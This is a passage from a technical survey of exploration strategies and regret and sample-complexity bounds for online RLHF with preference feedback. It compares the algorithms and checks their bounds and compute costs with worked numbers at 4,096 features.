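Many systems choose pairs without estimating uncertainty. The simplest method is to sample two answers from the policy. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes this as the usual practice in online RLHF and calls it passive, because exploration comes only from the policy's randomness. Other systems score several answers and show the best two, or the best and the worst.

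The table compares these methods on the three answers above, with C's widths at 0.9. It treats the scores as correct and sets β_t to 1. A standard measure of what a vote adds is σ′(z·θ) zᵀH⁻¹z, the new curvature along z relative to the curvature the learner already has in that direction.

| Pair | Regret | Information from the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Best two (A and B) | 0.05 | 0.0006 |
| Best and worst (A and C) | 0.40 | 0.17 |
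| Random (average of the three pairs) | 0.30 | 0.12 |

Users lose almost nothing when shown the two best answers, but a vote between A and C provides nearly 300 times as much information as a vote between the top two. The top two answers are usually similar, so the difference between their features is small.

Best-and-worst selection makes the same choice here as both of Li and colleagues' rules. But once votes have reduced C's widths to 0.5, their rules stop showing C, while best-and-worst selection keeps showing it and loses 0.4 each time. Votes are also less informative when the worst answer is clearly bad, because the outcome is nearly certain. In a simulated deployment, the shortlist rule earned more reward than all three simpler methods.

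### Deciding whether to ask

When both of Li and colleagues' rules select only A, the system in effect does not ask for a comparison. Other researchers make whether to ask an explicit decision and count the questions separately from the regret. Even when both answers are good, a question takes effort, because the user has to read both and choose.

*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that keeps every preference function that fits the past votes well enough. For each prompt, the system lists the answers that are best under at least one of these functions. If the list has only one answer, the system shows it without asking for a vote. Otherwise it draws two answers from the list, at first uniformly. Once the estimated total loss passes a threshold that grows with √T, it draws answers with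 lower estimated rewards less often.

The number of questions depends on the gap Δ, the smallest margin by which the best answer beats any other. Sekhari and colleagues prove that their algorithm asks at most on the order of min(T, D²/Δ²) questions in T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of candidate answers. D is the eluder dimension of a class of functions, which is roughly how many times a function's next value can be hard to predict from the values already seen. The algorithm doesn't need to know Δ.

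They also prove that large savings are impossible in the hardest cases. With A candidate answers and T rounds, any algorithm whose regret never exceeds the order of √(AT) must ask a number of questions proportional to T on some problem. In that problem, the gap between the best answer and the alternatives is √(A/T), which is only 0.004 with 16 candidates and a million rounds.

Near-ties like this are common among answers from a language model, since two drafts may differ by a single word. Sekhari and colleagues therefore give a second bound that does not assume a fixed gap and instead depends on how many prompts have nearly tied top answers. This bound guarantees few questions only if such prompts are rare.

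Ji and colleagues use a simpler test with a linear reward. After choosing a pair, their algorithm computes √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z), where Σ is the sum of zzᵀ over the pairs it has already asked about. If the result is at or below a threshold Γ, the algorithm shows the pair without asking for feedback and leaves the model unchanged. Otherwise, it redraws the first answer from the current policy, asks the user for feedback, and refits the reward head.

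Each question in an uncertain direction adds information there, and there are only d directions, so the total number of questions has a bound that does not grow with the number of rounds. The bound is 16dΓ⁻² log(3LB/Γ), where Γ is the threshold and L and B limit the lengths of the feature difference and the reward head. At d = 4,096, with LB = 1 and Γ = 0.1, this is about 22 million questions, and the regret theorem requires a much smaller Γ. Up to logarithmic factors, the theorem gives regret of order d²/Δ with order d²/Δ² questions, but the developer has to know Δ or search for a suitable value.

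For their experiment, Ji and colleagues adapted the idea to direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The reward is implicit in how far the trained model's probability for an answer has moved from its starting value. The algorithm asks for a label only when the two implicit rewards differ by less than 1.5. For all other pairs it trains on its own prediction, called a pseudo-label. (The inequality in their formula points the other way, but their explanation and query counts fit only this reading.)

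They started from a seven-billion-parameter model and a dataset of about 62,000 labelled pairs, and measured the average score on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning:

| Training | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0 | 57.29 |
| Ordinary training, all labels | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| Ordinary training, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| Selective questions with pseudo-labels | 32,000 | 59.01 |
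| Selective questions, no pseudo-labels | 38,000 to 43,000 | 58.44 to 58.50 |

Ji and colleagues conclude that selective questions match ordinary training with about half the labels, but the experiment is a weak test of label efficiency because ordinary training also lost almost nothing when it stopped at 35,700 labels. The advantage of selective questioning over that early checkpoint came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, where it scored 4.1 points higher. Its average over the other five was 0.3 points lower. Skipping the confident pairs without pseudo-labeling them brought no benefit, so any gain depended on the pseudo-labels. Pseudo-labels would be risky in a deployed system because training on confident predictions reinforces the ones that are wrong.

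### Measuring uncertainty with an ensemble

The difference between two predicted rewards is a poor measure of what a model has yet to learn, because a prediction near 50% can come from missing data or from split votes. In the worked case, this measure would rank A and B as the most uncertain pair, although their width of 0.05 makes them the best understood.

For a linear reward head, the curvature matrix distinguishes these two cases. For larger networks, researchers often use an ensemble, which is a set of reward models or reward heads trained on the same comparisons from different random starting weights. Their scores converge where data are plentiful and remain spread out elsewhere. Google DeepMind researchers use a more general form called an epistemic neural network, which takes a random index as an extra input. Each value of the index gives one plausible reward function.

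An ensemble also makes it easy to use Thompson sampling, an idea from 1933. The learner draws one plausible reward function at random and acts as if it were true. With a linear head, it can draw θ from a bell-shaped distribution centred on θ_t whose spread follows H_t⁻¹. If each confidence width in the worked case is two standard deviations, a random draw puts C above A about 4% of the time when C's widths are 0.9, and about once in 1,500 draws when they are 0.5. An answer's chance of appearing falls steadily as evidence against it builds up, whereas the rules of Li and colleagues exclude the answer at a threshold.

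*Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023) proposes drawing one language model from an ensemble and generating both answers with it, so the answers differ only because of random sampling. Double Thompson sampling instead draws two reward functions and shows the answer that each scores highest. The vote then helps to decide which of two plausible reward functions better reflects what people like.

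Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, compared this method with three others. In each round they took 32 prompts, and Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, drafted 100 answers to each. One of four rules then picked two:

- Passive exploration showed two random samples.
- Boltzmann exploration favoured answers with high scores from a single reward model, with a temperature setting that controlled how strongly.
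- Infomax showed the pair on which the plausible reward functions disagreed most about the likely vote.
- Double Thompson sampling showed the favourites of two randomly drawn reward functions.

A larger reward model, trained on human comparisons, simulated the votes. As in Li and colleagues' theory, the language model and the features stayed fixed, and only the head of the reward model was updated. But this head was a small neural network, and it was trained repeatedly on the latest 3,200 comparisons.

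Double Thompson sampling needed far fewer votes than passive exploration to reach high win rates against Gemini Nano. It also beat Boltzmann exploration, the best of the tested rules that had no estimate of uncertainty. Infomax had such an estimate but still did worse than double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax uses votes on answers that earlier feedback has shown to be poor. In the worked case with C's widths at 0.5, it would keep showing C, which cannot be the best answer. The shortlist rule guards against this by removing such answers before choosing the most uncertain pair.

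Double Thompson sampling would still need changes before it suited a live product. If both draws rank the same answer highest, it draws again, and after a set number of failures it picks the second answer uniformly at random from the 100 drafts. The system therefore always asks users for a comparison, and when it is most confident, one of the two answers is effectively random. This keeps a wrong estimate from becoming permanent, but it also means users see more poor answers.

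### Exploration while both models learn

In the 2024 experiment, the language model never changed. In another experiment, Asghari and colleagues from the same group updated both the language model and the reward model after every 64 simulated choices. They used each of their 200,000 training prompts once.

Their basic online algorithm samples 16 answers to each prompt and shows two of them at random. After the simulated vote, it updates the reward model and uses it to train the policy. The policy trains on the displayed pair, in both orders, and on the pair of highest- and lowest-scoring answers among the 16. It also trains on another 64 prompts without votes. Using best-and-worst pairs in training this way causes no regret, because users don't have to read them.

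The full algorithm adds what Asghari and colleagues call information-directed exploration. It replaces the linear reward head with an ensemble of small neural networks and uses their uncertainty to guide which answers to show. A single network of the same kind did not improve the other algorithms, which suggests that the benefit comes from the uncertainty estimate rather than the more flexible head.

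Continuous updating also made earlier online algorithms collapse after a period of improvement, and choosing better pairs would not fix this. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse with an "affirmative nudge", a small positive number added to each training signal. Without the nudge, an answer's signal is its predicted chance of winning minus one half. The signals for the two answers in a pair then sum to zero, so training pushes one answer up as hard as it pushes the other down. The nudge makes the sum slightly positive. Lower learning rates delayed the collapse but produced a worse final policy.

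Asghari and colleagues scored each trained policy by the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that the simulated rater preferred its answer to the starting model's. The full algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training on 200,000, a more than tenfold gain. They report that earlier work on active exploration found gains of two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts. They also expect a million choices to match a billion offline. That thousandfold gain is an extrapolation, which assumes that the offline trend continues up to a billion choices, 5,000 times the number of prompts they had.

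The tenfold gain is measured against a baseline that lacks continuous updates, the nudge and the ensemble, so better selection of pairs accounts for only part of it. The simulated votes also follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, while real votes do so only roughly. The experiment is strong evidence that a reward model can learn from far fewer comparisons in simulation. However, it counts labels and tests the resulting policy without penalizing the algorithm for poor answers shown along the way, so it does not show how much regret users would incur while the system collected comparisons.

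## What the regret and sample bounds promise

A regret theorem bounds the loss for every reward head and every sequence of prompts that its assumptions allow, whereas a simulation tests a selection rule against one simulated rater. Most of the theorems below assume that people vote according to the Bradley–Terry model and that one fixed θ* describes all their votes. The bounds depend mainly on the number of comparisons T, the number of features d and the non-linearity coefficient κ.

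### How flat the preference curve can get

The coefficient κ is the largest value of 1/σ′(z·θ) over all prompts, pairs of answers and allowed reward heads. It is large when people almost always choose the same answer from some pair, because the logistic curve is nearly flat there. If the reward difference is 5, people choose the worse answer in about seven of every thousand votes, and if it is 6, they do so in two or three. A learner has to detect that small change to tell the two reward differences apart.

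Li and colleagues show that κ is at most 2 + e^(2BL) + e^(−2BL), where B is the maximum allowed length of θ and L is the maximum length of a feature vector. The rewards of two answers can differ by at most 2BL.

| BL | Largest reward difference | Strongest possible preference | Bound on κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 9.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 98.2% | 57 |
| 3 | 6 | 99.8% | 405 |
| 5 | 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 |

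Theorists often set B and L to 1, which keeps κ small but rules out any preference stronger than 88%. People surely choose a correct answer to an arithmetic question over a wrong one more often than that. Li and colleagues measured a κ of about 172 ± 85 during their training runs. A κ of 172 corresponds to a reward difference of about 5.1 and a preference of 99.4%.

### The regret theorem and its proof

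For deployment, Li and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret over T rounds is at most of order d√(κT), up to logarithmic factors. The bound on average regret per round therefore falls in proportion to 1/√T, so reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many comparisons.

The proof starts from the selection rule, which keeps each round's regret below a small multiple of the confidence width of the pair shown. For the leader and challenger rule the multiple is 1.5, so

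Reg_T ≤ 1.5 β_T Σ √(z_tᵀH_t⁻¹z_t), summed over t = 1, …, T.

The last step is to show that the square roots can't stay large for long. Suppose there is one feature, its curvature starts at 1, and every comparison adds 1. The square root in round t is then 1/√t, and the first T of them add up to about 2√T. If d features share the comparisons equally, each gets T/d of them, and the total is about d × 2√(T/d) = 2√(dT).

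The elliptical potential lemma shows that no other sequence of pairs does much worse. Let V_t be a starting matrix plus the sum of zzᵀ over past comparisons. Adding a new pair multiplies the determinant of V_t by 1 + zᵀV_t⁻¹z, so a pair in a poorly covered direction increases the determinant sharply. The feature differences z have bounded length, which limits how large the determinant can become after T rounds. The sum of the zᵀV_t⁻¹z terms is therefore at most of order d log T. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of their square roots is at most of order √(dT), up to logarithms.

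The coefficient κ appears because the lemma concerns V_t, while the confidence widths use H_t. V_t gives every comparison weight 1, and H_t weights each one by its slope σ′. No slope is below 1/κ, so H_t is at least V_t/κ in every direction once the starting amounts are matched. A width measured with H_t is therefore at most √κ times one measured with V_t. Multiplying √κ by √(dT) and by the √d in β_T gives d√(κT).

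Li and colleagues compare this with earlier algorithms by Saha (2021) and by Saha, Pacchiano and Lee (2023), which refit after every vote and have regret bounds of order dκ√T. The new bound is smaller by a factor of √κ, which is about 3 when κ is 9.5 and about 150 when κ is 22,000. The total computation over T rounds also falls from order T² log T to order T, and storage stops growing. The √κ improvement comes from measuring the error with H_t, which a refitting algorithm can also do, so it does not depend on discarding the comparisons.

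For a linear reward and an unlimited choice of answers, every algorithm has regret of at least order d√T on some problem. A 2024 paper on Thompson sampling for dueling bandits proved this, according to *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026). The one-pass bound is therefore within a factor of √κ of the best possible in this setting.

An assistant that picks from 16 drafts faces an easier problem than one with infinitely many options. *Logistic Bandits with Õ(√(dT)) Regret without Context Diversity Assumptions* (2026) reviews lower bounds on regret for yes-or-no feedback on single options, which are of order d√T for infinitely many options and √(dT) for a fixed number. *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2020) gives an algorithm for feedback from comparisons, with regret of order √(dT) and a matching lower bound.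 At d = 4,096, √(dT) is 64 times smaller than d√T, so a better algorithm for short lists of drafts could in principle improve greatly on the one-pass guarantee.

Existing algorithms reach that rate only under extra conditions or with large additional terms. Several of the logistic-bandit methods require the options to vary enough from round to round, a condition that users' prompts may not meet. The 2026 algorithm drops that requirement, but its bound is of order κ√(dT) + κ^2.5 d^2.5, where d^2.5 alone is about a billion at d = 4,096.

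Without features, the lower bound on regret depends on the number of candidate answers, A. Sekhari and colleagues prove that any algorithm whose regret grows very slowly on each fixed problem still has regret of order √(AT) on some problem. With 16 candidate answers, √(AT) is only 4√T. The proof uses problems in which the same options return every round, so the learner doesn't have to apply what it learned from one prompt to another.

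### How many comparisons a good policy needs

Regret is the total reward lost while the system learns. A developer who gathers comparisons before release cares more about the sub-optimality gap, which is the expected reward the final policy loses per prompt. Li and colleagues bound this gap whether the developer is given the comparisons or chooses them.

In the first case, the learner runs the one-pass update through T given comparisons and then selects a policy pessimistically. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward that any θ in the confidence set would give, and it selects the policy for which this lowest value is highest. The gap is then at most of order

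√d × √(uᵀH_T⁻¹u), where u = E[φ(x, π*(x))] − v.

Here π* is the policy that always gives the best answer, the average is over prompts, and v is a reference vector the developer can choose freely. Subtracting v doesn't change any decision, because only differences in reward matter.

The number of comparisons affects this bound only through H_T. Suppose u has length 1, the starting curvature is 1, and each relevant comparison adds 0.2 along u. The second square root is then 0.22 after 100 relevant comparisons and 0.07 after 1,000. If the compared answers differ only in other directions, it stays at 1 no matter how many comparisons the developer collects. This can happen with logs of an old policy's answers.

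Active collection removes this dependence on luck. In each round, the learner queries the prompt and pair of answers with the largest confidence width. After T rounds, it averages its estimates θ_1, …, θ_T, and its policy picks the answer to each prompt that scores highest under that average. Li and colleagues prove that this policy's gap is at most of order d√(κ/T). For any prompt, the learner could in any round have queried the best answer against the policy's answer. The pair it did query was at least as uncertain, so the elliptical potential lemma bounds the uncertainty of both pairs. The bound on the gap holds for each prompt separately, which is stronger than a bound on the average.

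Setting the gap equal to a target ε and solving for T gives

T of order d²κ/ε².

Halving the target error or doubling the number of features requires four times as many comparisons. An earlier algorithm by Das and coauthors (2024) has a gap of the same order, but it refits every round, so its total computation is of order T² log T.

A deployed assistant cannot choose its prompts, but the regret theorem gives a similar result if the prompts come independently from one fixed distribution. A policy drawn at random from those used during the T rounds has an expected gap equal to the average regret per round, which is again of order d√(κ/T).

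Bounds are harder to obtain when the network beneath the reward head also changes. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies reward functions that are smooth but not linear in their parameters. Zhu and coauthors' (2023) earlier bound for such functions included a term that stayed above zero even with unlimited data. The new bound does not have this term, so the bound on the parameter error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n comparisons.

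The theorem requires the gradients of the reward differences to cover every direction in parameter space. Each comparison supplies one gradient, so this takes at least as many comparisons as parameters. A nine-billion-parameter reward model would need at least nine billion comparisons before the theorem applied. The result is useful for small networks but gives little assurance about language models with all their parameters trained.

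### The bounds at 4,096 features

The figures below are calculated from Li and colleagues' formulas and do not appear in their paper. They assume the 4,096 features used in the paper's experiments and B = L = 1, which makes κ about 9.5. They ignore constants and logarithms unless stated otherwise.

No round can lose more than 2, the largest possible reward difference, so regret can never exceed 2T even if the system always shows the worst answers. A bound is informative only when it is below 2T. For the one-pass algorithm, that requires

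d√(κT) < 2T, or T > d²κ/4,

which is about 40 million rounds. At 1.4 million comparisons, the number Meta collected for *Llama 2*, the bound is about 15 million while the worst possible regret is 2.8 million. The average loss per round that the bound allows falls to 0.2 after 4 billion comparisons.

The bound takes longer to become informative when rewards are larger. With BL = 5, the worst loss per round is 10, κ is about 22,000, and the bound becomes informative after about 3.7 billion rounds. The bound for active collection is no better. With BL = 1, the formula d²κ/ε² gives about 16 billion comparisons for a gap of 0.1 and 160 million for a gap of 1, which is half the worst possible gap.

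The constants make the bounds much weaker. Lemma 1 starts with a curvature λ of about 1.1 million in each of 4,096 perpendicular directions. Each comparison adds at most 1 to the total curvature across these directions, so doubling the curvature in every direction would take at least 4.7 billion comparisons. With the explicit constants from the proofs and a failure probability of 5%, the regret bound drops below 2T only after hundreds of trillions of rounds.

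The algorithm may still perform well in practice. The theorem covers even the hardest reward heads and the least helpful prompts, and its proof is loose at several steps. In their experiment on active collection, Li and colleagues reached 70.4% accuracy on held-out comparisons after training on 6,400 selected ones. With T = 6,400, the formula d√(κ/T) gives a gap of 158 on a scale whose maximum is 2. Accuracy and reward loss are different measures, but that accuracy shows that the model learned something the bound does not reflect. The bound is useful for how it scales, since it shows that the one-pass update can discard the data without worsening its dependence on T.

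A low effective dimension could make the regret bound informative sooner. Although there are 4,096 features, the differences between answers may lie mostly along a few dozen directions, such as length, tone or correctness. The determinant in the elliptical potential lemma would then grow mainly along those directions, and their number would replace d. With 64 such directions, the regret bound would become informative after about 620,000 rounds.

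That calculation still includes the √d in β_T. If a new version of Lemma 1 also replaced d with 64 there, the figure would fall to about 10,000 rounds, which a live product could easily reach. The prescribed λ is proportional to d, so it would have to shrink as well.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove similar bounds for kernel methods, which can use infinitely many features. Their bounds replace d with the maximum information gain, the logarithm of the largest volume that T comparisons can give the ellipsoid. This gain stays small when a few directions dominate. Their algorithm refits on all past comparisons, so the result does not transfer directly to the one-pass update. A developer can check whether such a bound would matter by computing the eigenvalues of the curvature matrix for real comparisons. A few large eigenvalues and thousands of tiny ones would indicate a low effective dimension.

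### Whether κ has to appear

Research on logistic bandits had already moved κ out of the leading term. In Zhang and Sugiyama's analysis, for example, κ affects only a term that grows much more slowly than √T. In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues still say they believe √κ is necessary in their setting, because they measure loss in reward while the bandit papers measure it in probability.

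It matters whether a learner is judged on predicted probabilities or on rewards. Where the logistic curve is flat, an error of 1 in the reward difference may change the predicted preference by less than half a percentage point. Judging the learner on probabilities ignores almost all of that error, while judging it on rewards counts the error in full. Votes on these pairs also reveal the least about the reward difference.

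Two papers from September 2026 nevertheless show that the leading term of the regret need not include √κ. Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove regret of order d√T + κd³ for linear rewards, using the same average loss over two answers as Li and colleagues. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a bound of order d√(BT) + d²B²/σ′(2B)² in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*. With L = 1, 1/σ′(2B) is the bound on κ, so the second term is d²B²κ².

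Both proofs rely on the fact that, as the system improves, it shows two good answers with similar rewards. The predicted preference is then close to 50%, where the logistic curve is steepest and a vote is most informative. Single options lack this property. The two rewards cannot differ by more than the answers' total loss relative to the best answer. A pair can therefore lie on the flat part of the curve only in a round with a large loss, and the proofs show that such rounds contribute little in the long run.

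The proof by Li and colleagues uses the smallest possible slope for every vote. The true slope for a near-tie is 0.25, but the proof uses 0.105 when κ is 9.5 and 0.000045 when κ is 22,000. The second value understates the information in the vote by a factor of 5,500.

The argument needs both answers to be good. If a system always shows an excellent answer beside a terrible one, the excellent answer has no regret, but the votes are predictable and provide little information. Zhang and colleagues conclude that controlling the loss of both answers helps even a developer who cares about only one of them. This supports Li and colleagues' choice of measure over one that lets the second answer be arbitrary.

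The two 2026 papers disagree about method. Both build on work by Bakhtiari and coauthors, whose measure of how hard a reward class is to explore applies only once the learner is near the truth. Ben Yahmed and colleagues object that nothing limits the regret before that point, and that it can grow in proportion to T for a family of models that includes the logistic one. They define a new measure that takes the local slope into account from the start. Zhang and colleagues keep the older approach but choose the second answer so that large errors in the reward difference can occur in only a limited number of rounds. For linear rewards, that number grows logarithmically with T. Their answer to the objection depends on this selection rule and would not work for a learner that picks single options.

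Moving κ to a later term helps only when T is very large, because the later terms are themselves large. The table shows each bound for d = 4,096 and B = L = 1, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Order of the regret bound | Rounds before the bound is below 2T | Work per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saha (2021) | dκ√T | 380 million | Grows with t |
| Li and colleagues | d√(κT) | 40 million | Constant |
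| Zhang and colleagues | d√(BT) + d²B²κ² | 820 million | Grows with t |
| Ben Yahmed and colleagues | d√T + κd³ | 330 billion | Grows with t |

The one-pass bound is the first to become informative, and it remains the smallest of the four until about 32 billion rounds, when the bound of Zhang and colleagues becomes smaller. Larger values of κ delay that point because the later terms grow faster than √κ. The 2026 results answer a theoretical question, but they don't give a better guarantee at any scale a company is likely to reach with this many features.

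The bounds may still point to better algorithms. Ben Yahmed and colleagues tested their algorithm on artificial problems with 10 features, 30 options and 2,000 rounds, repeated 20 times. It had lower regret than three earlier methods for linear rewards, including Saha's. They attribute this to the κ in the earlier methods' exploration bonuses, which makes those methods explore too much. They did not test the one-pass algorithm, whose bonus contains no factor of κ when written in terms of H_t.

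Both 2026 algorithms refit on all past comparisons in every round, and Zhang and colleagues list this computation as a limitation. The argument about near-ties seems to require only a confidence width that accounts for the local slope, and Lemma 1 provides one with constant computation per round. A one-pass algorithm with κ in a later term therefore looks achievable, though neither paper proves it.

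*Avoiding exp(R_max) Scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) gives a sample bound that is polynomial in the reward range R_max, whereas κ grows exponentially with it. Its algorithm, SE-POPO, has a gap of order R_max³√(d log|𝓡|/T), where |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions. This expression omits a logarithm and a term for the penalty on drifting from the starting policy. The proof handles pairs whose rewards differ by at most 1, where the logistic curve is still steep, separately from pairs with larger differences.

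Squaring R_max³ gives a factor of R_max⁶ in the number of comparisons, in place of κ, which is roughly e^(R_max) if R_max is the largest reward difference. But R_max⁶ is larger than κ when R_max is between about 1.2 and 17. At 10, for example, it is a million, compared with 22,000 for κ. Above 17, κ is larger, but with a reward difference of 17 people would choose the worse answer only about once in 24 million votes. The polynomial bound is an important theoretical result, but it would rarely give a smaller number for preferences like those Li and colleagues measured.

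SE-POPO's experimental support is more relevant to practice. According to the NeurIPS abstract, it needed fewer samples than methods with and without deliberate exploration, in two applications of RLHF and on public benchmarks. The motivating case is a question with an objectively correct answer, where preferences are heavily skewed. The abstract includes no claim that computation per comparison stays constant.

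### Faster rates with a penalty for drift

The usual penalty for drifting from a reference policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With a penalty weight τ, the aim of training becomes

expected reward − τ × KL(policy, reference policy).

The best policy for this aim multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(r/τ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Better answers become more likely, but the others keep some probability.

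Learning is faster under this aim because small errors in the estimated reward cause little loss. Suppose the reference policy picks two answers equally often, the better one has a reward that is higher by 1, and τ = 1. The best regularised policy then picks the better answer 73.1% of the time. A policy based on an estimated difference of 1.2 loses 0.0037 in the regularised objective, and one based on 1.1 loses 0.0010. Halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter because the loss is roughly proportional to the squared error. The squared error shrinks like 1/t, so the total loss over T rounds grows only like log T.

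*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) uses this to reduce the number of samples needed for a small gap ε from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε. At ε = 0.01, that is a drop from 10,000 to 100, before other factors. The paper also proves a lower bound of order log N/(τε), where N measures the size of the reward class, so the rate in ε is the best possible.

*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) obtains regret that grows with the logarithm of T. Its algorithm explores by adding a bonus to answers whose reward could be high. The algorithm in *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) uses no bonus. It draws one answer from the policy that is best under the current reward estimate and the other from the reference policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learned policy can raise or lower an answer's probability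 under the reference policy by at most a factor of e^(1/τ), so every answer the reference policy produces keeps appearing. That factor is about 2.7 for τ = 1 but about 22,000 for τ = 0.1, so a weak penalty leaves little of this exploration.

Logarithmic regret is less of an improvement over √T regret than it appears, because it is measured against a different policy. In the example, the best regularised policy picks the worse answer 26.9% of the time. It has no regularised regret, but it loses 0.269 per round by the measure Li and colleagues use, so its total loss grows in proportion to T. The fast rates measure how quickly the policy approaches its regularised target. Whether users are happy with that target depends on τ and the quality of the reference policy.

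The faster rates also extend to preferences that no reward function can represent. A group of people may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, but scores would have to put one of the three on top. In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues replace the reward head with a d by d matrix M and base the preference between a and a′ on φ(a)ᵀMφ(a′). M is skew-symmetric, so swapping the two answers reverses the sign of this expression.

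For example, let the three answers have features of length 1 at angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and let M have the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The product is then 0.866 for A against B, for B against C, and for C against A. The logistic function converts this to a 70% probability that the first answer in each pair is preferred. No answer is best, so the learner looks for a policy that does well against every alternative policy.

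Lee and colleagues prove that squared errors control the loss here too, for any penalty with enough curvature, not only KL. If the features cover all directions well enough, greedy sampling has regret of order (d⁴/τ)(log T)² or d²√T, whichever is smaller. At d = 4,096, d⁴ is about 3 × 10¹⁴, so the logarithmic form is of no practical use. A second method explores first and then commits to a policy. Its regret has no polynomial factor of d and depends instead on the rank of M, which is small if people's preferences involve only a few cycles. For a fixed τ, however, this regret grows at least as fast as √T.

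These results mostly concern the number of comparisons rather than the computation per comparison. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* refits by maximum likelihood on all earlier samples. Zhao and colleagues allow a general class of reward functions, for which a d by d matrix cannot replace the stored data. *Sharp Analysis* collects its data in two stages, not in a continuing stream.

*Dueling in the Dark*, by Saha, Theobald and Efroni, presents the algorithm closest in computation to the one-pass update. The algorithm also uses mirror descent, with gradients estimated from preferences, and has regret of order d√T even if an adversary chooses the rewards. Comparing several pairs at once reduces the regret by up to a factor of √d, or 64 at d = 4,096. But the algorithm solves a different problem, because it optimises a point in a continuous d-dimensional space, while an assistant has to choose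 among the answers its language model has drafted.

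## Keeping storage and compute constant in a language model

Li and colleagues present the practical gains of the one-pass method as updates that take constant time and don't require stored data. "Constant" means that an update takes the same memory and computation no matter how many comparisons came before it. An update can still require a lot of both, depending on the number of features d and on whether the developer updates only the reward head or the whole network beneath it.

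### The size of the curvature matrix

With 4,096 features, the curvature matrix has 16.8 million entries. Stored as 32-bit numbers, it takes about 67 megabytes, while the reward head takes 16 kilobytes. A stored feature difference is the same size as the head, so the matrix takes as much space as 4,096 stored differences. A learner that kept every comparison would use less memory than the one-pass learner until round 4,096, but 244 times as much after a million comparisons.

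Text takes less space to store than features. If the prompt and both answers total 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), then at four bytes per token, a comparison takes 4 kilobytes and a million comparisons take 4 gigabytes. But the language model has to process the text again before a refit can use it, whereas a refit can use stored feature differences directly.

### Applying the inverse

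The one-pass update multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a d by d matrix. Computing an inverse from scratch takes on the order of d³ operations, or 69 billion at d = 4,096, where an operation is one addition or multiplication. Li and colleagues point out that the work falls to the order of d² because each comparison changes the matrix only by a multiple of zzᵀ. The learner can store the inverse P = H⁻¹ and correct it with the Sherman–Morrison formula:

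(H + s zzᵀ)⁻¹ = P − s (Pz)(Pz)ᵀ / (1 + s zᵀPz).

The vector w = Pz is enough for the whole update. Let e = σ(z·θ_t) − y be the prediction error, s the slope at the old estimate, and q = z·w. The gradient is ez, so without the projection the new reward head is

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η e w / (1 + ηsq).

The learner then computes the slope s′ at the new estimate and subtracts s′wwᵀ / (1 + s′q) from P. Computing w and correcting P each take about 2d² operations, for a total of about 67 million, a thousandth of d³. Rounding errors build up over many corrections, so a careful developer would also store H and occasionally recompute the inverse from it, which doubles the memory to 134 megabytes.

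The conjugate gradient method solves H̃v = g for the vector v without computing the inverse of H̃. Starting from v = 0, each step moves v along a search direction by the amount that most reduces the error, then picks a new direction that doesn't undo the earlier progress. The method doesn't need the individual entries of H̃, only the product of H̃ with the current direction. When H̃ is the Hessian of some loss, this is called a Hessian-vector product, and software can compute it by differentiating the loss twice, without writing out the matrix.

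Li and colleagues say this approach takes on the order of d operations, but that requires a loss whose Hessian can be multiplied by a vector that quickly. Multiplying the true Hessian by a vector takes 2d² operations if the learner has stored the matrix, or about 4d operations per comparison if it has stored the comparisons. Conjugate gradients therefore can't use the full history in order d operations. Li and colleagues reach order d by replacing the Hessian with a simpler matrix.

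### The update beside a forward pass

A forward pass, or one run of a language model over a text, takes roughly two operations per weight for each token. A model with eight billion weights therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token, or 16 trillion for a comparison of 1,000 tokens. The Sherman–Morrison update adds 67 million operations, which is 0.4% of the work for a single token and about one part in 240,000 of the work for the comparison. Even a full inversion after every vote would take less computation than processing ten extra tokens.

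The system computes the candidate answers' features when it ranks them, so the update does not need another forward pass. The system only has to store the 16-kilobyte feature difference until the user votes.

Li and colleagues call d³ computation "prohibitive for LLMs" and describe even d² computation as demanding. This arithmetic does not support those claims for a head with 4,096 weights. It also casts doubt on their reason for giving up confidence widths, which is that the widths take too much computation. With 16 drafts, the leader and challenger rule needs 15 widths, and each takes one product of P with a vector. Together they take about half a billion operations, or 3% of the work for one token.

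By the same arithmetic, refitting takes little compute compared with running the language model, as long as the features stay fixed and the developer stores them. One gradient evaluation on a stored feature difference takes about 16,000 operations. A refit on a million comparisons needs about 13.8 million such evaluations, ignoring constant factors. That is 226 billion operations, or as many as the language model uses to process 14 tokens. If the developer refits after every vote, each refit would take as much compute as running the language model on a 1,000-token comparison only once there are about 50 million comparisons. That number could be much lower if the features are strongly correlated, because gradient descent then needs many more steps. Memory is a more serious constraint, because each pass of the refit reads all the stored feature differences, which take up 16 gigabytes at a million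 comparisons.

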